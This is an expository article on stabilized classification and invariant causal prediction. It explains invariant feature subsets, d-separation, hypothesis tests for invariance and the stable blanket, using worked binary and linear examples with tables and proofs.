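# Stabilized classification: choosing features by invariance and predictive accuracy

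## Why do accurate classifiers fail in new environments, and what is an invariant feature set?

Stabilized classification is a statistical method for training a classifier, a rule that predicts which class a case belongs to, when future cases may differ from those in the training data. It needs training data from several sources or conditions, and it bases its predictions on groups of features whose relation to the outcome stays the same across those sources or conditions. Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026) introduced the method in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*. They adapted it from stabilized regression, which Pfister, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression*, designed for numerical outcomes.

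Kühne and colleagues illustrate the problem with car insurance. An insurer sets premiums by using two features of a car, its colour and the amount of safety equipment, to predict the probability that the driver will file a claim. Both features correlate with claims in the insurer's records, but only the safety equipment affects them. Installing more safety equipment therefore lowers both the predicted and the true probability of a claim, while choosing a different colour to get a lower quote changes only the prediction.

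This can happen even if nothing went wrong in training. While colour and claims kept their old relation, colour made the predictions more accurate, so any procedure that maximises accuracy on past records would use it. The problem starts when something changes what determines colour, such as drivers responding to the price. Kühne and colleagues note that in usage-based insurance, insurers monitor drivers for a limited time to set the price, and drivers behave differently during that time, which makes the predictions worse. The change can also be unintended, for example when the insurer moves into another country or keeps an old model for too many years.

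### Environments, causal graphs and interventions

An environment is a labelled condition that part of the data comes from, such as a site, a period or an experimental setting. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (Bühlmann, 2020) gives the examples of records from ten countries, where each record's country is known, and economic data cut into consecutive blocks of time. The classifier may have to work in many more environments than these, such as every other country or every future period. The letter $E$ stands for the environment label and $e$ for a particular value of it.

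Reasoning about which relations will hold when the environment changes requires a model of how the data arise. A structural causal model has one equation for each variable, giving it as a function of its direct causes and an independent noise term. The equations define a directed graph, with an arrow from each direct cause to the variable it affects. A variable's parents are its direct causes, its children are the variables it directly affects, and its descendants are all the variables that can be reached from it by following arrows forwards.

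An intervention changes the equation of one or more variables and leaves the other equations as they are. It can be drastic (every car is now white) or mild (white cars become somewhat more common). The claim that the other equations stay the same is an assumption about the world, which Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) call "autonomy" in *Causal Inference*. They list it as the assumption by which structural models connect observed data with hypothetical interventions. Differences between environments can be represented in the same way. We add $E$ to the graph as a node without parents and draw an arrow from it to each variable whose equation differs between environments.

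### Invariant subsets

Let $Y$ be the outcome and $X_S$ the features in some subset $S$. The subset is invariant if

$$Y \perp\!\!\!\perp E \mid X_S,$$

which reads "$Y$ is independent of $E$ given $X_S$". For someone who already knows the values of the features in $S$, learning the environment does not change the probabilities of $Y$. Put differently, the conditional distribution $P_e(Y \mid X_S)$ is the same for every environment $e$. The definition always refers to some collection of environments, and a subset can be invariant across the training environments and lose that property when a new one joins them.

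The full set of direct causes of $Y$ is invariant as long as no intervention acts on $Y$ itself. The outcome follows the equation $Y = f(X_{\mathrm{PA}(Y)}, \varepsilon)$, where $\mathrm{PA}(Y)$ denotes the parents of $Y$ and the noise $\varepsilon$ is independent of them. Interventions on other variables may change how often each combination of parent values occurs, but they do not change $f$ or the distribution of $\varepsilon$. Given that the parents take the value $x$, $Y$ therefore has the distribution of $f(x, \varepsilon)$ in every environment $e$. Bühlmann calls this proof trivial and traces the observation to the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo in 1943.

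If these conditions don't hold, even the direct causes of $Y$ may not be invariant. For example, a new law on which accidents drivers must report would change the equation for $Y$. A hidden variable that affected both $Y$ and its parents would also violate the conditions, because the noise would no longer be independent of the parents. Including only some of the causes is not enough either. In an example from *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015), $Y$ has the parents $X_2$ and $X_4$, and invariance can fail if the analyst leaves out $X_2$ or replaces $X_4$ with a more remote cause, $X_5$.

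Invariance keeps the best prediction for each value of $X_S$ the same across environments, but accuracy can still vary. Some environments can have more hard cases, in which the outcome is close to a coin toss even for someone who knows $X_S$. Kühne and colleagues point out that in the special case where noise is simply added to a function of the parents, the expected squared error of a parent-based prediction equals the variance of the noise in every environment.

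The direct causes are not always the only invariant subset or the most predictive one. A larger set, called the stable blanket, can predict better.

### A running example

Kühne and colleagues have a small example with two features, small enough to work out by hand. All variables are 0 or 1, and the graph is $X_1 \to Y \to X_2$, so $X_1$ is a cause of the outcome and $X_2$ an effect of it. The equations amount to this:

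- $X_1$ is 1 with probability $e/10$.
- $Y$ is 1 with probability 3/4 if $X_1 = 1$, and with probability 1/4 if $X_1 = 0$.
- $X_2$ is a copy of $Y$, flipped with probability $e/10$.

The classifier is trained in environments $e = 1, 2, 3$ and then used in environment $e = 8$. The environment affects both features, but not the equation for $Y$.

A classifier that predicts $Y$ by copying $X_2$ is right whenever no flip occurs. Its accuracy is 90, 80 and 70 percent in the three training environments, and 20 percent at $e = 8$. A classifier that copies $X_1$ is right 75 percent of the time in every environment. If each training environment contributes equally many cases, copying $X_2$ averages 80 percent accuracy on the training data, against 75 percent for copying $X_1$. Someone choosing by average training accuracy would therefore copy $X_2$, which does much worse than guessing at $e = 8$.

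Adding $X_1$ to $X_2$ does not help. Suppose an analyst pools the three training environments in equal parts and predicts the more common outcome for each combination of the two features. The only combination with a nearly even split is $X_1 = 1$, $X_2 = 0$, where $Y$ is 1 in about 48 percent of cases, so the prediction is 0. The prediction equals $X_2$ in all four combinations, so the classifier with both features has the same 20 percent accuracy at $e = 8$ as the one with $X_2$ alone.

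With two features, there are four subsets to check, including the empty one, which means predicting from the overall frequency of $Y$ alone. The table follows from the equations by Bayes' rule.

| Subset | Probability | $e=1$ | $e=2$ | $e=3$ | $e=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | $P_e(Y=1)$ | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| $\{X_1\}$ | $P_e(Y=1 \mid X_1=1)$ | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| $\{X_2\}$ | $P_e(Y=1 \mid X_2=1)$ | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
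| $\{X_1, X_2\}$ | $P_e(Y=1 \mid X_1=1, X_2=1)$ | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.43 |

Only the row for $\{X_1\}$ is constant, and the corresponding probability for $X_1 = 0$ is 0.25 throughout, so $\{X_1\}$ is the only invariant subset. The other rows already vary across the training environments, so an analyst could have seen that those subsets are not invariant without any data from $e = 8$.

One can also get this answer from the graph, without any probabilities. The criterion is d-separation, which Judea Pearl introduced in 1985, according to *Graphs for margins of Bayesian networks* (2014). A path is any route along the arrows, regardless of their direction. A set $S$ blocks a path if it contains the middle node of a chain ($A \to B \to C$) or fork ($A \leftarrow B \to C$) on that path. It also blocks a path that has a collider, a node where two arrows meet head to head ($B$ in $A \to B \leftarrow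 C$), if $S$ contains neither the collider nor any of its descendants. If $S$ blocks every path between $E$ and $Y$, then $Y$ is independent of $E$ given $X_S$. The converse requires faithfulness, the assumption that no dependencies happen to cancel exactly.

Two paths connect $E$ and $Y$ in the example. The chain $E \to X_1 \to Y$ is open unless $S$ includes $X_1$, which is why the empty subset fails. The path $E \to X_2 \leftarrow Y$ has a collider, so it is closed unless $S$ includes $X_2$. The table shows why including $X_2$ opens this path. What $X_2 = 1$ implies about $Y$ depends on how often flips occur, which depends on the environment. The subset $\{X_1\}$ therefore blocks both paths, $\{X_2\}$ leaves both open, and $\{X_1, X_2\}$ blocks the chain but opens the collider path.

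Kühne and colleagues built the example to show how strict the definition of invariance has to be. Among classifiers that use only $X_2$, copying it is the most accurate choice in all three training environments, so a criterion that required only the best yes-or-no classifier to stay the same would wrongly accept $X_2$. They show that invariant risk minimization, an earlier method that looks for a representation of the features with the same best predictor everywhere, also accepts $X_2$ if its loss counts only right and wrong answers. With a loss that scores the predicted probabilities, the method would reject $X_2$, because the best predictions (0.79, 0.68 and 0.61) differ across the environments.

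More training data from the same environments would not rescue the pooled classifier. Pfister and colleagues have a linear version of the same structure in which the size of the problem is explicit. There $Y$ equals $X_1$ plus noise, and $X_2$ equals $Y$ plus noise plus a shift $I$ that the environment sets. All noise terms and $X_1$ have variance 1. If $V$ is the variance of the shift across the training environments, least squares on the pooled data gives, with unlimited data,

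$$\text{weight on } X_1 = \frac{1+V}{2+V}, \qquad \text{weight on } X_2 = \frac{1}{2+V}.$$

With no variation between environments, both weights are 1/2. With $V = 8$, they are 0.9 and 0.1. The weight on $X_2$ approaches zero only as the training environments become extremely different. For any finite $V$, a new environment that raises the shift by $c$ changes every prediction by $c/(2+V)$ but leaves $Y$ unchanged. Variety among the training environments therefore helps ordinary regression somewhat, but a large enough shift in deployment can still make its predictions arbitrarily bad.

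### Checking invariance with limited data

The table gives exact probabilities, but in practice an analyst has a finite sample, in which frequencies differ between environments by chance even when the subset is invariant. The analyst can use a hypothesis test to judge whether the differences are larger than chance would explain. The null hypothesis is that the subset is invariant across the training environments. The p-value is the probability of seeing differences at least as large as those in the data if the null hypothesis is true, so a small p-value is evidence against invariance.

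For the empty subset in the running example, if the sample has 100 cases from each training environment and $Y = 1$ in 30, 35 and 40 of them, a standard chi-squared test for equal proportions gives a p-value of about 0.33. Differences at least this large would appear in about a third of samples even if the environments were identical. With 1,000 cases per environment and the same percentages, the p-value is about 0.00002.

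A significance level is a cutoff chosen in advance, often 0.05; the analyst rejects the hypothesis if the p-value falls below it. In stabilized classification the corresponding cutoff is the invariance level, $\alpha_{\mathrm{inv}}$, and a subset remains a candidate if its p-value is at or above it. A type I error is rejecting a true hypothesis, which here means discarding an invariant subset. A type II error is failing to reject a false one, which here means keeping a subset that is not invariant. The power of a test is the probability that it rejects a subset that is not invariant.

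A valid test at the 0.05 significance level rejects an invariant subset at most 5 percent of the time (a type I error), but the level does not limit how often the test keeps a subset that is not invariant (a type II error). That depends on the sample size, the choice of test and, as Bühlmann stresses, how much the observed environments differ. A high p-value from a small sample is therefore weak evidence of invariance. With 100 cases per environment, the test above would keep the empty subset at the 0.05 level, although its true frequencies range from 0.30 to 0.40 in training and reach 0.65 at $e = 8$.

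For a classifier that has to work somewhere new, type II errors are usually more dangerous. Wrongly rejecting $\{X_1\}$ would mean losing a classifier with 75 percent accuracy, but keeping $\{X_2\}$ can lead to one with 20 percent. Raising the cutoff makes type II errors less likely. However, to discard the empty subset in the sample of 100 per environment, the cutoff would have to be above 0.33, and at that level the test would also reject a truly invariant subset about one time in three.

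## How did invariance across environments become a statistical test?

Researchers took decades to apply Haavelmo's observation in reverse and treat invariance in data as evidence about causes. Bühlmann dates this step to his 2016 journal article with Peters and Meinshausen, and suggests it came so late because invariance is much easier to detect in today's large data sets. Their method, invariant causal prediction (ICP), aims to find direct causes of $Y$. It tests every subset of features for invariance and reports the features common to all accepted subsets. Stabilized classification also tests every subset, but uses the accepted subsets differently because its aim is prediction.

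### One hypothesis for each subset

Peters and colleagues work mostly with linear models. For a subset $S$, their null hypothesis is that a single regression equation holds in all environments:

$$H_{0,S}: \quad Y^e = \mu + X_S^e\,\beta + \varepsilon^e \ \text{ for every } e, \qquad \varepsilon^e \perp\!\!\!\perp X_S^e, \quad \varepsilon^e \sim F.$$

The superscript $e$ marks the environment. The intercept $\mu$, the coefficients $\beta$ and the noise distribution $F$ can be anything, but they must be the same in every environment. The distribution of the features can differ between environments in any way.

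In practice they test the slightly weaker hypothesis that the regression coefficients and the standard deviation of the residuals are equal in all environments. One of their two proposed procedures leaves out an environment $e$, fits least squares to the data from the others, and predicts the outcomes in $e$. If the hypothesis is true, the prediction errors should be no larger than the noise and the uncertainty in the coefficients can explain. With normal noise, a suitably scaled sum of squared errors follows an F distribution (Chow, 1960), which gives a p-value. The analyst repeats this for each environment and rejects $S$ if any of the p-values is below $\alpha$ divided by the number of environments.

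The faster, approximate procedure fits one regression to the pooled data and compares the residuals across environments. For each environment, a t-test compares the mean residual there with the mean elsewhere, and an F-test does the same for the variance. After a correction for the number of environments, the p-value for $S$ is twice the smaller of the two results. The procedure also works for yes-or-no outcomes if the analyst fits a logistic regression and compares the mean residuals. Some of the tests in stabilized classification work similarly.

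A subset is accepted if its test does not reject it. The output of ICP is the intersection of the accepted subsets:

$$\hat S = \bigcap_{S:\; H_{0,S} \text{ not rejected}} S.$$

A feature is therefore in $\hat S$ only if no accepted subset does without it.

The analyst needs to know only which environment each case comes from, not what the interventions were or which variables they changed. The analyst can even create environments by splitting a single data set on a variable, as long as that variable is not $Y$ or a descendant of $Y$.

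### The guarantee and its proof

Let $S^*$ be the set of parents of $Y$, and suppose that $H_{0,S^*}$ is true. This is the case in a linear model if no intervention acts on $Y$ and no hidden variable affects both $Y$ and its parents. If each test rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most $\alpha$, then

$$P(\hat S \subseteq S^*) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

In words, with probability at least $1-\alpha$ the output contains only true causes.

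If the test accepts $S^*$, then $S^*$ is one of the sets in the intersection $\hat S$, so $\hat S \subseteq S^*$. The test accepts $S^*$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$ because $H_{0,S^*}$ is true.

ICP does not need a lower cutoff to account for the number of subsets it tests, even though 13 features give 8,192 tests. Running thousands of tests at the 0.05 level normally requires a lower cutoff, because every true hypothesis is another opportunity for a false rejection. But in ICP, only a false rejection of $S^*$ can lead to a false claim. As long as $S^*$ is accepted, wrongly rejecting another invariant subset may enlarge $\hat S$, but $\hat S$ stays inside $S^*$. Wrongly accepting a subset that is not invariant can only shrink $\hat S$. Lowering the cutoff would let more subsets pass and make the output needlessly small.

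An analyst who looks for the causes of many outcomes needs to correct the significance level for multiple testing. When Peters and colleagues looked for causes of the activity of thousands of yeast genes, they divided the level by 1,479, the number of genes that the experimenters had deleted.

The guarantee requires $S^*$ to be invariant, but it does not require faithfulness, and it holds even if the environments do not differ. If neither $S^*$ nor any other subset is invariant, a powerful test rejects every subset, and ICP makes no causal claim, which is uninformative but not wrong. If $S^*$ is not invariant but some other subset is, $\hat S$ may contain features that are not direct causes. Peters and colleagues show that, under some further assumptions, $\hat S$ still contains, with high probability, only ancestors of $Y$, meaning variables from which a chain of arrows leads to $Y$.

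Their simulations agree with the theory. They drew 100 linear settings, generated 1,000 data sets from each, and ran ICP at the 0.05 level. It made false selections in at most about 5 percent of the data sets in every setting, while every other method had an error rate of 40 percent or more in some settings. ICP was the best method for finding the complete set of parents in only 23 of the 100 settings, whereas LiNGAM, which infers causal directions from non-normal noise, was best in 54.

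### Why the output is often small or empty

In the running example with the graph $X_1 \to Y \to X_2$, the population version of ICP, which uses the exact probabilities, correctly returns $\{X_1\}$, the only invariant subset. With 100 cases from each training environment, the empty subset had a p-value of about 0.33, so the test accepts it. The intersection of the accepted subsets is then empty, and ICP reports no causes, regardless of the other three test results. With 1,000 cases per environment, the test rejects the empty subset, and $X_1$ can appear in the output.

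ICP can return an empty set even with unlimited data. With just one environment, for example, nothing can vary between environments, so the empty subset is trivially invariant. With several environments, the result depends on which variables they change. A larger example from Kühne and colleagues, with five features, shows this. $Y$ has parents $X_1$ and $X_2$ and children $X_3$ and $X_4$. $X_2$ also affects $X_1$ and $X_4$, and $X_4$ affects $X_5$. In their version, the environment changes $X_1$ and $X_4$. The table adds two variants in which it changes only one of them. The invariant subsets follow from d-separation, assuming faithfulness.

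| The environment changes | Invariant subsets | Output of ICP |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ and $X_4$ | $\{X_1,X_2\}$ and $\{X_1,X_2,X_3\}$ | $\{X_1,X_2\}$ |
| only $X_1$ | $\{X_1,X_2\}$ plus any of $X_3, X_4, X_5$ | $\{X_1,X_2\}$ |
| only $X_4$ | every subset of $\{X_1,X_2,X_3\}$, including the empty one | empty |

Changing $X_4$, an effect of $Y$, shows only that $X_4$ and $X_5$ do not belong in an invariant subset, and gives no evidence that any variable is a cause. Changing $X_1$ is enough to find both parents of $Y$, $X_1$ and $X_2$, even though no intervention targets $X_2$. An invariant subset must contain $X_1$ to block the chain $E \to X_1 \to Y$. But $X_1$ is also a collider on the path $E \to X_1 \leftarrow X_2 \to Y$, so including it opens that path, and only including $X_2$ can block it again.

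Peters and colleagues prove that, in linear models with normal noise, intervening on a single parent of $Y$ identifies all the parents, except at coincidental parameter values, if that parent is directly affected by all the others and affects none of them. Intervening separately on every variable other than $Y$ is also enough, provided each intervention shifts the variable or changes its noise. Adding environments can never make the population output smaller, because a subset has to be invariant across all of them. Merging environments gives each test more data but can hide the differences the test relies on.

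Strongly correlated features cause another problem. If either of two features can replace the other, the test may accept one subset with only the first and another with only the second, so the intersection of the accepted subsets contains neither.

The yeast application used the activity of 6,170 genes in 160 samples of normal yeast and 1,479 strains with one deleted gene each. For each outcome, Peters and colleagues preselected ten candidate causes and tested subsets of at most three. Out of roughly nine million possible pairs of a deleted gene and an affected gene, ICP identified eight. The researchers then checked each pair against the strain that lacked the supposed cause, which they had held out of the analysis, and found six of the eight effects. Random guessing would be right 9.2 percent of the time, and each competing method's top eight pairs contained one or two true effects.

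They also applied ICP to a yes-or-no outcome, whether a US pupil went on to earn a bachelor's degree, using 13 features of 4,739 pupils. They split the pupils into two environments, those living more than 10 miles from the nearest four-year college and those living closer. Of the 8,192 possible subsets of features, 1,565 passed. Only two features had confidence intervals that excluded zero. A high test score raised the probability of a degree, and having a father without a college degree lowered it. Leaving a feature out gives it a coefficient of zero, so both features must have been in all 1,565 subsets that passed. The result is plausible, but they had no experiment to check it against.

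### Nonlinear relations

The guarantee holds for any kind of model, provided the test rarely rejects the true parents. A linear test can violate this condition when the true relationship is nonlinear. Suppose $Y = X^2$ plus noise, and the environments shift the mean of $X$. The subset $\{X\}$ is invariant, but the best straight line differs between environments, so with enough data a linear test rejects $\{X\}$.

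Heinze-Deml, Peters and Meinshausen (2017), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models*, therefore kept the search over subsets and the intersection but replaced the test. Their null hypothesis is the general definition of invariance, $Y \perp\!\!\!\perp E \mid X_S$, with no assumption about the shape of the relation. Conditional independence is difficult to test without such assumptions. They compared a range of tests and found that a simple one, the invariant residual distribution test, was quite robust across many simulated settings. It fits a flexible nonlinear model to the data pooled over all environments, then tests whether the residuals have the same distribution in each environment. Stabilized classification uses an adapted version of this test.

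The performance of all the tests depended heavily on the causal structure, which the analyst does not know, and high power became hard to achieve when $Y$ had more than two parents. Nonlinear ICP extends the guarantee to more situations, but it does not make the output less conservative.

### Replacing the yes-or-no decision

ICP turns every p-value into a decision, so a subset that barely passes affects the output as much as one that fits perfectly. Two Bayesian methods from 2025 avoid this by computing degrees of belief. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data*, treat the invariant subset as an unknown quantity with a prior distribution $p(S)$. After seeing the data, the probability of a subset is

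$$p(S \mid \text{data}) \;\propto\; p(S) \prod_{e}\prod_{i} \frac{g(y_{ei} \mid x_{ei,S})}{p_e(y_{ei} \mid x_{ei,S})},$$

where $i$ runs over the cases in environment $e$. The denominator is the probability of the observed outcome under a model for environment $e$ alone, and the numerator is its probability under one model for all environments together. For an invariant subset the two models agree and the ratio is 1. For any other subset the common model fits worse, and the product goes to zero as data accumulate.

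For the empty subset in the running example, with 100 cases per environment as before, the product is about 0.33. It equals the earlier p-value only because the example compares exactly three proportions. The empty subset therefore loses some credibility but is not ruled out, whereas in ICP it would have made the whole output empty. With 1,000 cases per environment and the same percentages, the product is about 0.00002.

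Wu and colleagues prove that the probability concentrates on the true subset, assuming that only one subset is invariant. In the five-feature example, two subsets are invariant, $\{X_1,X_2\}$ and $\{X_1,X_2,X_3\}$. If the distributions were known, the ratio would be 1 for both, so the choice between them would depend only on the prior. An approximate version of their method handled all 6,169 features in the yeast data at once and was the most accurate of the methods they compared.

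*Bayesian Hierarchical Invariant Prediction* (Madaleno, Sand and colleagues, 2025) fits one regression with all the features instead of scoring subsets. Each feature has a separate coefficient for each environment, and these coefficients come from a common distribution. A feature counts as invariant if its effect is credibly different from zero and its coefficients hardly vary between environments. A "pooling factor" measures this variation, and tends to 1 if the coefficients are equal and to 0 otherwise.

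This avoids the search over subsets, but it tests a different property. In the linear example with $Y = X_1 + \text{noise}$ and $X_2 = Y + \text{noise} + I$, suppose the shift $I$ is constant within each environment. Regressing $Y$ on both features then gives coefficients of 1/2 and 1/2 in every environment, and only the intercept changes. If the model allows a separate intercept for each environment, both features pass the test, although $X_2$ is an effect of $Y$ and $\{X_1, X_2\}$ is not invariant. Excluding such cases would require further assumptions.

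### From finding causes to predicting

ICP's guarantee limits false claims about causes but doesn't cover predictive accuracy. $\hat S$ is often not useful for prediction, even when every feature in it is a true cause.

The intersection of invariant subsets need not be invariant. Suppose the running example has an additional feature $X_0$ that affects $X_1$. The environment now sets the probability that $X_0 = 1$ to $e/10$, and $X_1$ is a copy of $X_0$, flipped with probability 1/10 in every environment. $Y$ depends on $X_1$ as before. The invariant subsets are $\{X_0\}$, $\{X_1\}$ and $\{X_0, X_1\}$, since each blocks the chain from $E$ to $Y$, and their intersection is empty. The empty set is correct as a statement about causes, because it contains no false ones. But it is not invariant, since the frequency of $Y=1$ is 0.34, 0.38 and 0.42 in the three training environments and 0.62 at $e=8$.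 Because $Y=1$ is the less frequent label in training, a classifier without features would always predict 0 and be right in 38 percent of cases at $e=8$, while the classifier based on $X_1$ is right in 75 percent.

Even when ICP finds all the parents, it can leave out useful information. In the five-feature example, the child $X_3$ belongs to an invariant subset but not to the intersection. Kühne and colleagues simulate a linear version in which the noise in $Y$ has variance 0.16, so this is the expected squared error of the best prediction from $X_1$ and $X_2$. $X_3$ equals $1.2\,Y$ plus noise with variance 0.25. Adding it reduces the expected squared error to

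$$\frac{1}{1/0.16 + 1.2^2/0.25} \approx 0.083,$$

about half as much, and this holds in every environment.

Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, made prediction the goal. Transfer learning means using data from some tasks to do well on another, and the tasks play the role of environments. Their algorithm looks for a subset that is invariant across the training tasks and also predicts well. Kühne and colleagues call the resulting rule "invariant most-predictive" and write it as

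$$\hat S_{\max} = \underset{S \text{ accepted}}{\arg\max}\; s_{\mathrm{pred}}(S),$$

where $s_{\mathrm{pred}}$ is a score for how well the model based on $S$ predicts in the training environments. With exact probabilities, the rule would choose $\{X_1,X_2,X_3\}$ in the five-feature example. In the example with $X_0$, it would choose $\{X_1\}$ or the equally accurate $\{X_0, X_1\}$.

Rojas-Carulla and colleagues found that their algorithm identified suitable subsets when there were enough training tasks. They also proved that predicting from an invariant subset is optimal against a certain kind of adversary. They acknowledged that an invariant subset may not always exist, but using approximate invariance still made predictions more robust in their experiment with real data. In related work on domain adaptation, which adapts a predictor to a particular new setting, Magliacane and colleagues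 (2018) also looked for features that leave the conditional distribution of the outcome unchanged.

The change of goal makes type II errors more harmful. In ICP, wrongly accepting a subset can only remove features from the output. Under the most-predictive rule, the wrongly accepted subset may be used for all predictions. This is quite likely, because features with an unstable relation to the outcome often predict best in training.

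This can easily go wrong in the original running example. Suppose each training environment again has 100 cases, and a chi-squared test of $\{X_2\}$ compares the environments separately for $X_2=0$ and $X_2=1$ and adds the two statistics. At the 0.05 level, this test fails to reject $\{X_2\}$ in about one sample in five. ICP would then report no causes, because $\{X_1\}$ and $\{X_2\}$ share no features. The most-predictive rule would usually choose $X_2$, which does better than $X_1$ in training, and so select the classifier that fails at $e=8$. Kühne and colleagues say they use stabilized regression, which averages the predictions from several accepted subsets, because of this dependence on a single subset.

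## Which invariant feature set predicts best?

An analyst who knows the causal graph can use it to identify the most predictive invariant subset without testing or scoring any subsets. Pfister and colleagues call this set the stable blanket. It contains all the direct causes of $Y$ and often some effects of $Y$. The graph is usually unknown, so stabilized classification has to use the data to search for invariant subsets that predict well, and ideally it would find the stable blanket.

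### From the Markov blanket to the stable blanket

In a single environment, the relationship between the features and $Y$ doesn't vary, so the best feature set is one that contains all the available information about $Y$. The smallest such set is the Markov blanket, $\mathrm{MB}(Y)$. Given its features, all other features are independent of $Y$. In a graph without hidden variables, it consists of $Y$'s parents, its children and the children's other parents.

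The children's other parents belong to it because they help interpret the children. Suppose a blood test reads high in patients with a certain disease and also in older patients. Even if age has no effect on the disease, a doctor who knows the patient's age can better judge whether a high reading indicates the disease.

With several environments, the Markov blanket may include a child of $Y$ whose equation differs between them. Let $\mathrm{CH}(Y)$ be the children of $Y$, and $\mathrm{CH}_{\mathrm{int}}(Y)$ those that the environment changes directly. Kühne and colleagues describe these children and all their descendants as the forbidden descendants of $Y$:

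$$\mathrm{DE}(Y)_{\mathrm{forb}} = \mathrm{CH}_{\mathrm{int}}(Y) \cup \mathrm{DE}(\mathrm{CH}_{\mathrm{int}}(Y)).$$

The stable blanket is the Markov blanket of the graph that remains after removing them:

$$\mathrm{SB}(Y) = \mathrm{PA}(Y) \,\cup\, \big(\mathrm{CH}(Y) \setminus \mathrm{DE}(Y)_{\mathrm{forb}}\big) \,\cup\, \big(\mathrm{PA}(\mathrm{CH}(Y) \setminus \mathrm{DE}(Y)_{\mathrm{forb}}) \setminus \{Y\}\big).$$

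In words, it contains the parents of $Y$, the children of $Y$ that are not forbidden, and the other parents of those children.

The stable blanket always lies between the parents and the Markov blanket, $\mathrm{PA}(Y) \subseteq \mathrm{SB}(Y) \subseteq \mathrm{MB}(Y)$. If the environment changes none of the children of $Y$, no features are forbidden, so the stable blanket equals the Markov blanket. If it changes all of them, the stable blanket contains only the parents. Changes to the parents do not affect the stable blanket.

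The two blankets differed in 458 of 1,000 random graphs that Pfister and colleagues generated, each with 11 variables, four of them intervention targets. In 72 of those graphs the stable blanket was empty, because $Y$ had no parents and all its children were forbidden. In these cases, the best invariant prediction is the overall average of $Y$.

In the five-feature example from Kühne and colleagues, the Markov blanket consists of the parents $X_1$ and $X_2$ and the children $X_3$ and $X_4$. $X_5$, an effect of $X_4$, doesn't improve the prediction once $X_4$ is known. The stable blanket depends on what the environment changes. The first row is the original example, and the other two are the variants from the discussion of ICP.

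| The environment changes | Forbidden descendants | Stable blanket |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ and $X_4$ | $X_4$, $X_5$ | $\{X_1,X_2,X_3\}$ |
| only $X_1$ | none | $\{X_1,X_2,X_3,X_4\}$ |
| only $X_4$ | $X_4$, $X_5$ | $\{X_1,X_2,X_3\}$ |

In the last row, ICP returns no causes even with unlimited data, but the stable blanket still has three features. If the training environments change only $X_1$, as in the second row, $X_4$ is invariant and useful there, and an analyst without the graph has no reason to leave it out. A classifier that uses $X_4$ can then fail if someone starts to manipulate $X_4$ after deployment. The analyst therefore needs the stable blanket for all the environments that may occur, but the training data may not show which children of $Y$ are at risk of being manipulated.

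### Which effects of the outcome are safe to use

An effect of $Y$ can carry information that the causes lack. The causes determine how likely each outcome is, while an effect depends on which outcome occurred. In the running example with the graph $X_1 \to Y \to X_2$, the best prediction from $X_1$ is right 75 percent of the time. If we add a second child $W$, a copy of $Y$ flipped with probability 1/5 in every environment, the best prediction from $X_1$ and $W$ is right 80 percent of the time, again in every environment.

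The predicted probabilities improve more than the accuracy does. Cross-entropy measures their quality as the average negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gave to the class that occurred, so lower is better. It falls from 0.56 with $X_1$ alone to 0.42 with $X_1$ and $W$.

$W$ is safe to use only together with $X_1$. Without $X_1$, the probability that $Y=1$ given $W=1$ is 0.63 at $e=1$ and 0.88 at $e=8$, because $Y=1$ is much more common at $e=8$.

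The other parents of a child can also be necessary for invariance. Suppose the environments are hospitals whose patients differ in age. The same high blood test result then indicates a different probability of disease in different hospitals, unless the classifier also uses age. In the graph, including the test opens the path $E \to \text{age} \to \text{test} \leftarrow \text{disease}$, and including age closes it.

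An invariant feature set must leave out a manipulated child's descendants as well as the child itself. Suppose the running example has another feature $Z$, a copy of $X_2$ flipped with probability 1/10 in every environment. Although the equation for $Z$ never changes, $P_e(Y=1 \mid X_1=1, Z=1)$ is 0.93, 0.90 and 0.85 in the three training environments and 0.51 at $e=8$. It changes because $Z$ is a noisy copy of $X_2$, and the relationship between $X_2$ and $Y$ depends on the environment. This is why d-separation treats a descendant of a collider like the collider itself.

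If the other parents of a forbidden child have no other link to $Y$, including them is harmless but doesn't improve prediction, because they only help in interpreting the child, which is excluded.

### Best among the allowed features

Pfister and colleagues prove that no feature set with the same conditional mean of $Y$ in every environment has a lower expected squared error than the stable blanket. For a yes-or-no outcome coded as 0 and 1, the conditional mean is the probability of $Y=1$, so these sets are exactly the invariant subsets. The theorem covers only squared error averaged over environments, so another invariant subset might still do better in a particular environment.

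Kühne and colleagues prove a stronger result. Let $N$ be the set of all features that are not forbidden descendants, $R_e(f)$ the expected loss of a predictor $f$ in environment $e$, and $f_{\mathrm{SB}}$ the conditional mean of $Y$ given the stable blanket. Then for every predictor $f$ that uses only features in $N$,

$$R_e(f) \ge R_e(f_{\mathrm{SB}}) \quad \text{for every environment } e.$$

The predictor $f$ can be any function of these features, and need not be invariant. The result holds for any loss where predicting the mean of $Y$ minimizes the expected loss, whatever the distribution of $Y$. Examples are squared error, cross-entropy and the Brier score (the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome).

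The proof has two steps. The first shows that in every environment

$$\mathbb{E}_e[Y \mid X_N] = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_{\mathrm{SB}(Y)}] = f_{\mathrm{SB}}(X).$$

The stable blanket is a Markov blanket within $N$, so the remaining features in $N$ add no information about $Y$. It is also invariant, so its conditional mean does not depend on $e$. To see the invariance, consider how a path from $E$ can reach $Y$:

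- It may arrive through a parent of $Y$, which is in the stable blanket and blocks it.
- It may arrive through a forbidden child. The path then has arrows pointing away from both $E$ and $Y$, so it must contain a collider. The collider nearest to $Y$ is forbidden, along with all its descendants, so the path stays closed.
- It may arrive through an allowed child. Either the child itself blocks the path, or it is a collider and its other parent on the path does.

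In the second step, we fix the values of $X_N$. Then $f$ gives a single number, and by assumption no number has a lower expected loss than the conditional mean, which is $f_{\mathrm{SB}}(X)$ by the first step. Averaging over all values of $X_N$ gives the inequality.

Plain accuracy is not a loss of this kind, because it depends only on whether the predicted probability is above or below 1/2. But the first step applies to any loss, so predicting the more likely class under $f_{\mathrm{SB}}$ also gives the highest accuracy that any classifier restricted to $N$ can reach.

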